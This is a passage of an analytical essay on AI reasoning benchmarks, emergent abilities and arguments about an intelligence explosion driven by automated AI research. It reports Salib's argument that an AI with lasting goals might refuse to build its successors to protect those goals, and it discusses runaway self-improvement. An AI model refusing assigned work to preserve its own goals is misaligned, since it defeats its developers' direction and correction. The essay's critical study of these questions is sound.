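OpenAI had tried similar settings on Sol in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the result. Sol had scored 7.8 per cent on the games that ARC Prize keeps back for testing and 13.3 per cent on the public ones. Tripling the higher score gives only 40 per cent, so the newer model, and not only the harness, must have contributed a lot.

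But Sol scored 95 per cent on the public games with a different harness, Schema, built by Zeng and colleagues. Schema has a model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything it has seen so far, and use it to plan ahead. The team raised the score slightly by rerunning the weaker games at a higher effort setting and keeping the better result, and developers can study public games while they build a harness. Even so, the rise from 13 to 95 per cent is very large for a model whose training hadn't changed.

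Astra also built compact symbolic models of the games, which Marcus found vindicating, but it did so without Schema. Part of its advantage over Sol may therefore be a better method, which Sol could follow when software imposed it. Choosing a good method is part of reasoning, so Astra's progress was real. But if Sol could already carry out each part of the method, that progress looks less like an entirely new capacity.

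Scores still differ between harnesses. In ARC Prize's December results, which Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a provider adapter and 70.3 per cent with the standard harness. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 per cent respectively. In the winning entry in the competition for research papers, a model could use code to search a complete record of what it had seen and done.

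A perfect score also doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person can. In September, GPT-6 Astra already used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that this was AGI. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported users' complaints about faults in GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

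### Emergent abilities and the "mirage" reply

Researchers were arguing about sudden jumps well before ARC-AGI-3. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to them in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. For example, the small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems, and accuracy rose sharply only at about 13 billion parameters. This suggested to many readers that models acquire new abilities suddenly at a certain size.

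*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers had marked the answers. If the right answer to a sum is 4,812, all-or-nothing marking gives zero to both 4,813 and 7, although 4,813 is nearly right. When the three researchers counted the wrong digits instead, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the apparent emergent abilities in a large collection of tests showed up under just two ways of marking, both all-or-nothing.

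The same thing happens with any task in which every step has to be right, like the chains of 1,000 steps described earlier. If a task has 20 steps and a model never corrects a mistake, its chance of success is its reliability on one step raised to the power of 20:

| Reliability on each step | Success on the 20-step task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If a model's reliability on each step of a long task rises gradually from 80 to 99 per cent, the model can go from hardly ever completing the task to usually completing it. A researcher who recorded only completed tasks would see that change but not the gradual improvement behind it.

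A test can also produce a jump because its questions are about equally hard. Suppose scores follow the S-shaped curve from earlier with *k* = 2, and every question requires level 5. As a model's ability rises steadily from 3 to 4, 5, 6 and 7, its score goes from 2 per cent to 12, 50, 88 and 98. The model improves by the same amount each time, but its score rises by only 10 points on the first and last steps, compared with 38 on each of the middle two. Chollet's series of tests partly makes up for this, because each new version can distinguish between systems that score near the maximum on the previous one.

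### What the arithmetic leaves unexplained

The 20-step example shows how smooth improvement can look sudden, but not why the improvement happened or how fast it will continue. As an illustration, if ARC-AGI-3 scores were success rates on 20-step tasks, March's 0.51 per cent would mean 77 per cent reliability on each step, July's 7.8 per cent would mean 88, and September's 62.7 per cent would mean nearly 98. The share of wrong steps would have fallen from 23 per cent to 12, and then to just over 2. Even after allowing for the way errors multiply, there was a burst of progress in the summer that still needs explaining. The real score also measures efficiency, so these figures are only rough.

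The example also assumes that a model never notices its mistakes. If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and then learns to catch and repair half its errors, its reliability on each step rises to 95 per cent and its success on the whole task triples from 12 to 36 per cent. The ability to check its own work might appear quite suddenly or improve by degrees like the rest, and we can't determine which from a score for whole tasks.

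Some jumps may have nothing to do with how answers are marked. The mirage argument accounts for most, but not all, of the cases examined in the paper that proposed it. The card task showed that a model that can write down intermediate results can do something no model of its kind could do without writing. A smooth curve on one measure therefore doesn't rule out an abrupt change inside the model.

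But if Astra had crossed a threshold to general reasoning that Sol had not, it should have pulled far ahead of Sol on most kinds of task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 162 for Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for Astra on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. The index might understate a leap if models already score nearly perfectly on many of its tests. Still, Astra's gain on the index looks ordinary, and much less dramatic than its gain on ARC-AGI-3.

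Sol's own record is even harder to reconcile with a threshold between the two models. Before scoring 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, so OpenAI found the low score puzzling. A system that can prove such a result can clearly reason, yet it did worse at simple puzzle games than people with no training.

The ARC-AGI scores therefore give little support to the threshold view. They moved through many intermediate values, and they changed greatly with memory and software while the model stayed the same. They don't rule out a threshold that language models crossed earlier, perhaps before anyone built ARC-AGI-3, but if there was one, a great deal of important variation remained after models crossed it.

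The jumps can also reflect real changes in what AI can do. Much of the work of building an AI system consists of long tasks in which every step has to be right, so gradual gains in reasoning could still fairly suddenly increase how much of that work AI can do.

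## The argument from reasoning to an intelligence explosion

Some people treat the fact that AI systems reason at all as grounds for expecting an intelligence explosion. Written out in full, their argument is:

1. The system can reason.
2. AI research is reasoning work.
3. So the system can do AI research.
4. The successors it builds do AI research better than it does.
5. Each gain makes the next one come at least as fast.
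6. Nothing else holds progress back.

Premises 5 and 6 concern the strength of the feedback and the supply of inputs such as computing power. They matter only if the first four hold, because otherwise there is no feedback loop to speed up.

### Some reasoning and enough reasoning

Whether premise 3 follows from the first two depends on how much ability the first premise claims. A similar argument shows why: Ben can cook, running a hospital kitchen is cooking work, so Ben can run a hospital kitchen. If "can cook" means that Ben can boil an egg, the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means that he can do all the cooking a hospital needs, the conclusion follows, but watching him boil an egg no longer shows that the first premise is true.

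"Can reason" has the same two meanings. Premise 1 is true if the system draws some conclusions by inference, and a model that settles an open problem in mathematics clearly does. Premise 3 requires the system to have enough of the kinds of reasoning that AI research uses. A system could be excellent at proofs and still fail as a researcher because it is poor at one other skill the work requires.

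People who hold the threshold view can easily miss this ambiguity, because they might conclude from one impressive proof that a system can do any intellectual work. Even if it could do so eventually, we could infer little from that about how much research it will do next year.

### From Good's machine to the September 2026 paper

I. J. Good avoided the ambiguity by starting from the much stronger premise that a machine outdoes every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so premise 3 is true by definition and premise 4 is very plausible.

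The definition doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine, and a machine that reasons may fall far short of it. It also doesn't establish how fast the improvements would come. A machine that outdid every engineer might still need twenty years to design its successor, which might need thirty to design the next. Good asserts premises 5 and 6 with the word "unquestionably" but doesn't argue for either. A machine could also surpass any one person without surpassing the thousands of people who build AI together.

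Eliezer Yudkowsky's version requires only a system that is good enough at improving AI, not one that beats everyone at everything. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he treated self-improvement as a kind of investment. A system uses its thinking to improve that thinking, and the important question is how much extra ability it gains for the next round. Yudkowsky thought the gains could be large, partly because humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees with brains that are only a few times larger. As the debate about culture showed, brains may account for only part of that difference.

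The argument took its current form in September 2026, when Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, described a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at research and development (R&D), they add to the effective research workforce. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The paper drew attention because its authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

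The paper states, as fact or firm expectation, that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them and are on track to automate most AI R&D within a few years. It presents the automation of all AI R&D and an intelligence explosion, defined as years of progress taking months or less, only as possibilities. It describes its evidence that the self-improvement loop could overcome diminishing returns and other frictions as preliminary and sometimes mixed. It also states that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, though they are probably getting close.

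Olson (2026) dropped some of this caution in the Axios article *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, writing that, according to the paper, AI that can automate its own improvement "will create" an explosion, where the paper says "could". Later in the article, Olson did report that the authors consider an explosion far from certain.

Chan and colleagues argue for premise 3 directly, from how well AI systems perform research tasks and how quickly those systems are improving, without relying on premises 1 and 2. Proving that language models truly reason, or that they only imitate reasoning, would therefore barely affect their case.

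### Why human reasoning has not exploded

If reasoning were enough for runaway self-improvement, it should already have happened in humans. People have reasoned for many thousands of years, and nobody has yet redesigned their own brain to reason better.

The usual reply is that AI is software, so people can copy it, speed it up and edit it. A human researcher takes about twenty-five years to raise and educate, and much of what they know is lost when they die, whereas a company can copy a trained model as soon as it has the chips to run the copy.

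Chan and colleagues estimate how many copies that might be. OpenAI alone can generate roughly 10¹³ tokens of text a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper takes as a day's work for one researcher. Dividing the first number by the second gives

$$\frac{10^{13}}{5\times 10^{5}} = 2\times 10^{7},$$

or 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

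The calculation assumes that AI systems are already expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, so it shows what would follow from premise 3 but doesn't support it. If the model has poor judgement, all 20 million copies have it too, and they may well make the same mistakes at the same time. Chan and colleagues themselves point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

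They also suggest imagining the reverse case, where companies have a tenth as many researchers. Progress would probably slow dramatically, they argue, so a much larger workforce might speed it up dramatically. The second claim doesn't quite follow from the first. A restaurant with ten stoves and ten cooks would suffer badly if nine cooks left, but hiring ninety more would not produce ten times as many meals.

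Improving an AI model by editing it is harder than copying it. Developers can change any of the billions of numbers that make up a model, but they mostly don't know which changes would make it a better researcher. They instead train it further or train a new one, then test the result. An AI system trying to improve itself would face the same difficulty until humans or AI systems understood its workings much better.

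Even so, the reply answers the simple objection from human history. People lacked a quick way to turn an insight about thinking into more or better thinkers, and AI companies have one. But the argument then depends on the ability to copy and retrain systems, which a system doesn't get from reasoning.

### Many accumulated parts

The economist Robin Hanson debated these questions with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Hanson thinks a mind is capable mainly because it has accumulated a great many useful parts, such as facts, methods and habits. If he is right, no single insight will make an AI much better at everything. Improving it means improving a very large number of parts, and a lone project is unlikely to outdo everyone else working on them.

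Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart hoped the team would use its tools to build better tools, then use those to build even better ones. The tools were excellent and much of the world later adopted them, but the team never raced ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important component, the engineers' brains. Their brains did most of the thinking, and the computer mouse did not improve them. An AI system that designs AI would be improving the designer itself.

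Language models provide some support for each view. The models needed an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson would expect, and the developer of one of the best systems for ARC-AGI-2 attributed the system's score to many complementary choices. But a single training method produces models that can discuss law, write programs and prove theorems, so one improvement to the method can raise many abilities together.

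Having many AI workers also weakens Hanson's objection. Suppose an AI system has 1,000 parts, and an engineer needs a month to improve each one. Ten engineers would take more than eight years to improve them all. A thousand AI engineers working at the same speed would take a month, if they could work on all the parts at once. Ability could therefore consist of many parts and still improve very quickly. Hanson's doubt that one project would leave the rest of the world behind is harder to answer, but an explosion could also happen across several companies.

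### Chollet on brains and civilisations

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, attacked the idea in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always adapted to a situation, so there is no general intelligence that a machine could increase without limit. For example, a human brain placed in the body of an octopus would probably struggle to control it.

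Yudkowsky answered that a mind only has to do well in the real world, not in every imaginable one. The argument for an intelligence explosion requires even less, only that a system do well at AI research. That research takes place mostly on computers, in text and code, which is the environment that suits language models best. A system could therefore design its successor even if it couldn't function in other environments, such as the sea.

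Chollet also argued that individual brains achieve very little by themselves. None of the billions of people who have lived has designed anything more intelligent than a human alone. Civilisation does this kind of work, through language, books, tools and institutions that build up over centuries. A machine slightly cleverer than one person is therefore unlikely to manage it alone either.

This is a good objection to the idea of a machine improving itself in isolation, and it exposes a weakness in Good's definition, which compares the machine with individual people. It is much less effective against the modern argument. Developers train language models on a large part of what civilisation has written, and a company can run very many copies, which can use the same tools and read the same papers as its staff. The right comparison is therefore between two research communities, and a research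 community can build better AI, as several are already doing.

Chollet also observed that science already improves itself, since scientists use discoveries to make better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he judged that science progresses at a roughly steady pace despite exponentially growing resources, because each advance makes the next one harder. The philosopher David Thorstad has developed this objection in more detail.

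### Thorstad on ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level, but he disputes the growth in intelligence that would have to follow. Defenders of the hypothesis usually imagine machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Nick Bostrom's model, for example, has intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, growing a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becoming infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such claims need very strong evidence, and that showing that such growth is physically possible is not enough.

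Fast growth in the past is a poor guide to future growth, because it often stops. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, but in the 2000s it produced less than one. The capacity of computer chips doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but chip research became eighteen times less productive over that time, so companies had to put far more money and people into it to maintain that pace.

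The example of chips can also support the other side. Doubling every two years for 43 years is an improvement of about three million times. If chips could have done the research themselves, and each doubling had doubled the number of researchers, the workforce would have grown far more than enough to offset an eighteenfold fall in productivity. Real chips couldn't do research, but an AI system that satisfied premise 3 could. Diminishing returns therefore don't rule out acceleration, which depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. That balance may be quite different for AI software than for chips.

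Thorstad also argues against a more extreme claim than the one in the September paper. Chan and colleagues would count a few years of progress in a few months as an explosion, even if progress slowed soon afterwards. Thorstad distinguishes the claim he criticizes from weaker economic claims, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. His demand for strong evidence is most persuasive against the view that growth will continue until machines are as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

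### Agents on open-ended research

None of these critics shows that AI can't do AI research. The most direct way to find out whether it can is to have it try. Most tests of this kind set a numerical target, such as training a small model as fast as possible, and a computer checks the result. But much research has no such target, and someone has to decide which hypotheses are worth testing, what evidence would settle the question and when to give up.

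Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied this using "shadow evaluations". They took the central question from each of two good research papers that were not yet public, so no model could have seen the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. An AI agent worked on each question, and researchers who had written the original papers then marked the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

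The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for experiments, and full access to a computer and the internet. They handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People had to fix only one technical fault for them. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

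But both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas that resembled those of the human authors, but dropped them after small, weak tests. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that might reveal unfamiliar data, found that none worked, and concluded that a model's internal workings held no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

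The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when a good researcher might have started again. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent.

The agents constantly drew conclusions, often too early and from too little evidence, so these weaknesses don't look like an inability to draw them. The agents lacked a sense of how much evidence is enough, when a paper is good enough to publish, and when a plan has failed. One could call this a kind of reasoning too, but then premise 2 obscures how many kinds of reasoning AI research requires.

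Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result isn't specific to one model. Stronger models have come out since. It is also unclear how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended. If most of it is improving a known metric, agents could do much of it without good judgement about what to study.

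AI systems already do well at research with measurable goals. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods and data to reduce ten faults in language models that public tests can measure, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the faults and largely preserved the models' general abilities. This is AI research, so premise 3 already holds for part of the field.

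Chan and colleagues cite one of the better-known signs of progress, an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a conference workshop, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when a major AI conference had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted ones would have been rejected if the review were repeated. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten will get at least one accepted about 65 per cent of the time.

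### Research taste

Researchers call the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing "taste". *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests it by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses only judgements the researchers felt strongly about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

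The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77 per cent. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Someone guessing by coin toss would match Fable 5's score about 4 per cent of the time, and the best of many such guessers would often match it. The test therefore gives little evidence that any of the models has taste in this field, and it can't show which has more.

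The human figure also needs careful interpretation, because researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time before they talked to each other. Discussion, together with leaving out the less confident judgements, raised this to 68 per cent, and restricting the test to large differences in score raised it to 77 per cent. The models had no partner to talk to. A researcher working alone may therefore not have much taste of this kind either, and some of what we call good judgement may come from arguing in groups. A company could let several AI systems argue too, though the agents in the shadow evaluations made poor use of the criticism they received.

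*IdeaTaste* (2026) measured taste on a much larger scale, by comparing over 90,000 research proposals from AI agents with what human researchers went on to publish. The agents fell well short of matching the human work, though they were better at finding the directions a research community works on than the concrete approaches it pursues. The comparison measures resemblance to other researchers, not whether an idea is right, so a brilliant outsider would score badly. But when experts rated the proposals without knowing who wrote them, those whose ideas appeared in no human paper got the lowest ratings, so the agents probably weren't seeing opportunities that everyone else had missed.

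According to Chan and colleagues, however, AI systems in some situations predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work out. A model can learn from many such predictions when experiments soon show whether they were right. Nobody can check as quickly whether a proposal about the risks of future AI systems was good. Taste also seems to come in degrees, and AI may have more of it where results come back quickly.

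Models can also acquire good judgement through training. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choices they face partway through a long task, and used the eventual outcome to decide which direction was better. Training improved the models' choices, and they then completed more tasks. Poor judgement is therefore a limitation of current systems, with no sign so far that it is permanent.

### Better successors

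Premise 4 is that the AI systems that an AI helps build will be better at AI research. A successor could be better because it is more capable, or because it costs less to run, so that a company can afford more copies. Lower costs help only with work that the system can already do. A million copies of the agent that stopped exploring after five hours would not obviously have written a better paper, although some of them might have done better by chance.

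Greater capability would help more, but it rarely increases evenly across skills. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but they were not as strong at judging safety proposals. If each generation improves most at skills that are easy to measure, weakness in the other skills could delay a growing share of the research.

This isn't inevitable, since researchers may find ways to measure those skills, as they are trying to do with taste. But "better" in premise 4 is ambiguous in the same way as "can reason" in premise 1. A successor will almost certainly be better at some things, while the argument works only if each successor is better at the parts of AI research its predecessor was worst at.

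### An AI that declines to improve itself

All of this assumes that an AI system able to build a better one would do so. Most writers on the subject find that obvious, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. The legal scholar Peter Salib disagrees. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a more capable AI threatens its less capable creator for the same reasons it threatens humans. Words such as "want" and "fear" are shorthand here for how a system that pursues goals would behave.

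Suppose a company trains an AI to make paper clips by rewarding it for every clip. During training, the AI comes to value bending metal into the shape of a clip, which is slightly different from making clips. The AI then considers training a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor might discover that casting clips in moulds is faster, and come to value casting. It would make more paper clips, but it would also compete with the first AI for all the metal. That would be a disaster by the first AI's values, so the first AI would do better not to build the successor.

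Copying the reward doesn't help, because training can give a system goals that differ from what its developers reward. To pass on its actual goals, the AI would have to find them among billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret. It would face the same unsolved problem as human developers, which is alignment, or making an AI pursue the goals its creator intends.

Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger and solving alignment. It has a reason to forgo an improvement it could otherwise make only if alignment comes last, as it does in two of the six possible orders. Salib expects alignment to come last because it seems the hardest of the three. He therefore predicts that, if AI systems get to decide, progress will pause for a time once AI reaches roughly the human level.

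AI systems that don't want to build their successors may have to anyway, and the loop that Chan and colleagues describe doesn't depend on their willingness. Companies tell AI systems to help build the next model as part of their ordinary work, and could retrain any system that refused. Salib accepts that humans might create dangerously capable AI without any willing help from AI. His argument also assumes a system with lasting goals that a successor could frustrate. A system whose main goal is to complete its current task has no such reason to refuse, even when the task is to train its replacement.

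## Feedback strength and the conditions for acceleration

Progress could slow down even if an AI system reasons well, does AI research and helps build better successors. Suppose a new system makes researchers 10 per cent more productive, but the next improvement is 20 per cent harder to find because the easy ones are gone. That improvement will take about 9 per cent longer than the last one. If it is only 5 per cent harder to find, it will take about 5 per cent less time than the last one. The system reasons equally well in both cases. Premise 5, that each gain makes the next one come at least as fast, therefore depends on how much each gain helps and how much harder the remaining work becomes.

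### Progress as a power of capability

Economists often describe this kind of feedback with the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r.$$

Here *A* is a measure of capability, *dA/dt* is the speed at which it grows, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* is the strength of the feedback. If *r* is 0, capability doesn't affect speed, and *A* grows by the same amount every year. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed, which gives exponential growth. If *r* is 2, doubling capability quadruples the speed.

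The effect on doubling times is easy to work out. Going from 2 to 4 covers twice the distance of going from 1 to 2, at 2ʳ times the speed. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2ʳ, or 2¹⁻ʳ, times as long as the one before. At *r* = 0.7 it takes 23 per cent longer, and at *r* = 1.3 it takes 19 per cent less time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the times in months are:

| Doubling | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.3 |
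|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 14.8 | 12 | 9.7 |
| Third | 18.2 | 12 | 7.9 |
| Fifth | 27.6 | 12 | 5.2 |
| Tenth | 78 | 12 | 1.8 |
| First ten together | 363 | 120 | 56 |
| All doublings, without end | no limit | no limit | 64 |

Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand. This takes 30 years at *r* = 0.7 and less than five at *r* = 1.3. At *r* = 1.3, the infinitely many doublings that follow all occur within the next eight months, so growth is singular.

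Human population growth once followed a similar pattern, though much more slowly. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to *r* = 2. More people had more ideas, and better technology could feed more people. The pattern didn't last, as Thorstad's population figures show.

### Duplicated work and harder ideas

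The value of *r* for AI research depends on two effects that the economist Charles Jones included in a 1995 model of growth. In his model, technology improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta},$$

where *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each one is.

The exponent *λ* accounts for researchers duplicating or hindering one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress if *λ* were 1, but raises it by only 52 per cent if *λ* is 0.6. The exponent *β* accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If *β* is 0.3, the percentage growth rate achieved by a team of fixed size falls by 19 per cent each time technology doubles.

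With a fixed number of human researchers, *r* is 1 − *β*, which is less than 1, so progress gradually slows. Jones suggested that technology had nevertheless kept growing exponentially because population growth had increased the number of researchers.

AI changes this because better technology can itself supply more researchers. Let *C* be the computing power available for research, and let *A* be how efficiently AI systems use it. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the research workforce is *L* = *CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

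$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

With computing power held fixed, this is the earlier equation with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.3, *r* is 1.3. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the pace by 52 per cent through extra researchers, and harder problems cut that higher pace by 19 per cent, for a net gain of 23 per cent. With *β* = 0.9 instead, *r* is 0.7 and progress slows.

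The history of a technology reveals the ratio of *λ* to *β* if its growth was steady, because the growing workforce must then have just offset the growing difficulty. For chips, which improved about three million times while research became eighteen times less productive, the ratio is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\ln 3{,}000{,}000}{\ln 18} \approx 5.2.$$

Any ratio above 1 is enough for acceleration, but the ratio for AI software is probably much lower than it was for chips.

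Ord points out that this is a model of a "labour explosion", because *A* measures how cheaply AI systems run, not how intelligent they are. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But the model also assumes that AI already does all the research and does it as well as people.

### Faster than exponential, but not singular

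In the equation *dA/dt* = *kAʳ*, capability becomes infinite at a finite date for any *r* above 1. Ord argues that this is partly an artifact of using a power of *A*. If each AI researcher's productivity instead grew in proportion to the logarithm of the research community's size, a researcher in a community of a million would be twice as productive as one in a community of a thousand. Total progress would then follow *dA/dt* = *kA* log *A*.

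This is the intermediate kind of growth mentioned earlier, which outpaces every exponential but never becomes infinite. In the continuous equations, it occurs only in a narrow zone between exponential and singular growth. Ord's main result is that it becomes the normal case once you account for how long each round of improvement takes.

The equations above assume that every improvement, however small, immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help with research. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. If every generation takes six months, there are only ten generations in five years, however much each one improves. Suppose the first generation doubles capability, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and so on. After ten generations, capability would be about 36,000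 trillion times higher, but still finite.

To reach infinity by a finite date, infinitely many generations must fit in before that date. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite.
- Capability keeps rising past every level as the number of generations grows.

Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on satisfy the first condition, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit. No finite gain in capability per generation, however large, can produce a singularity with the second set of times. Adding just one unit per generation is enough with the first.

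The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process of the first kind in 1985. He imagined AI systems taking over the research that doubles the speed of computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast and finish the next in one year and the one after that in six months. If this pattern continued, computer speed would become infinite after four years. But this would require designing, manufacturing and installing new chips in a month, then in a day, and eventually in a second.

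Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the most advanced method of printing chips takes decades, and improving how a model is trained takes months. An AI system can rewrite its own harness in seconds, but that changes only a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would probably soon run out.

Growth can still be fast if generation time has a minimum. Suppose each generation doubles capability, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before. Without a minimum, infinitely many generations would fit into 48 months. If no generation can take less than one month, the first nine take about 44 months and raise capability 512-fold. After that, capability doubles every month, which is about a 4,000-fold increase each year. Ord thinks a sequence like this is plausible, in which growth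 speeds up as machines replace people, continues at a fast exponential rate, and then levels off as it approaches some limit.

### What measurements can show

Ord's results also limit what anyone can learn from recent growth rates. A singularity depends on the whole future course of growth, so measurements from a limited period can't confirm it or rule it out. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. In the standard equation, rising growth rates mean that a singularity is coming. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would outpace every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time.

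Even telling acceleration from deceleration is hard near the boundary at *r* = 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 12.4 months at *r* = 0.95 and 11.6 months at *r* = 1.05. Measures of AI capability are far too rough to distinguish these two cases.

Whether growth counts as faster than exponential can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a given opponent. Whether growth is singular depends much less on the scale, because if a quantity reaches infinity, so does its logarithm. Time horizons are a special case, because an infinite one would mean only that a system never failed at the kind of tasks in the test. The system might still lack abilities that the test doesn't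 cover.

Ord recommends that AI companies report their generation times, since growth can become singular only if those times shrink. In July 2026, he told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that self-improvement probably won't ignite an intelligence explosion, stressing the "probably". He doesn't find this especially reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

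### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues ask when acceleration becomes self-sustaining with human labour and computing power held fixed, a more modest question than whether growth is singular. They answer it using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. For example, if 1 per cent more fertiliser gives 0.3 per cent more wheat, the elasticity is 0.3.

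Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, or how little training computation is needed to reach a given capability. Efficiency affects the search for further improvements in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find directly. Greater efficiency also produces more capable AI, which then helps with the search. Progress accelerates if

$$e_1 + e_2 \times e_3 > 1,$$

where *e*₁ is the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of new improvements, *e*₂ is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and *e*₃ is the effect of efficiency on capability.

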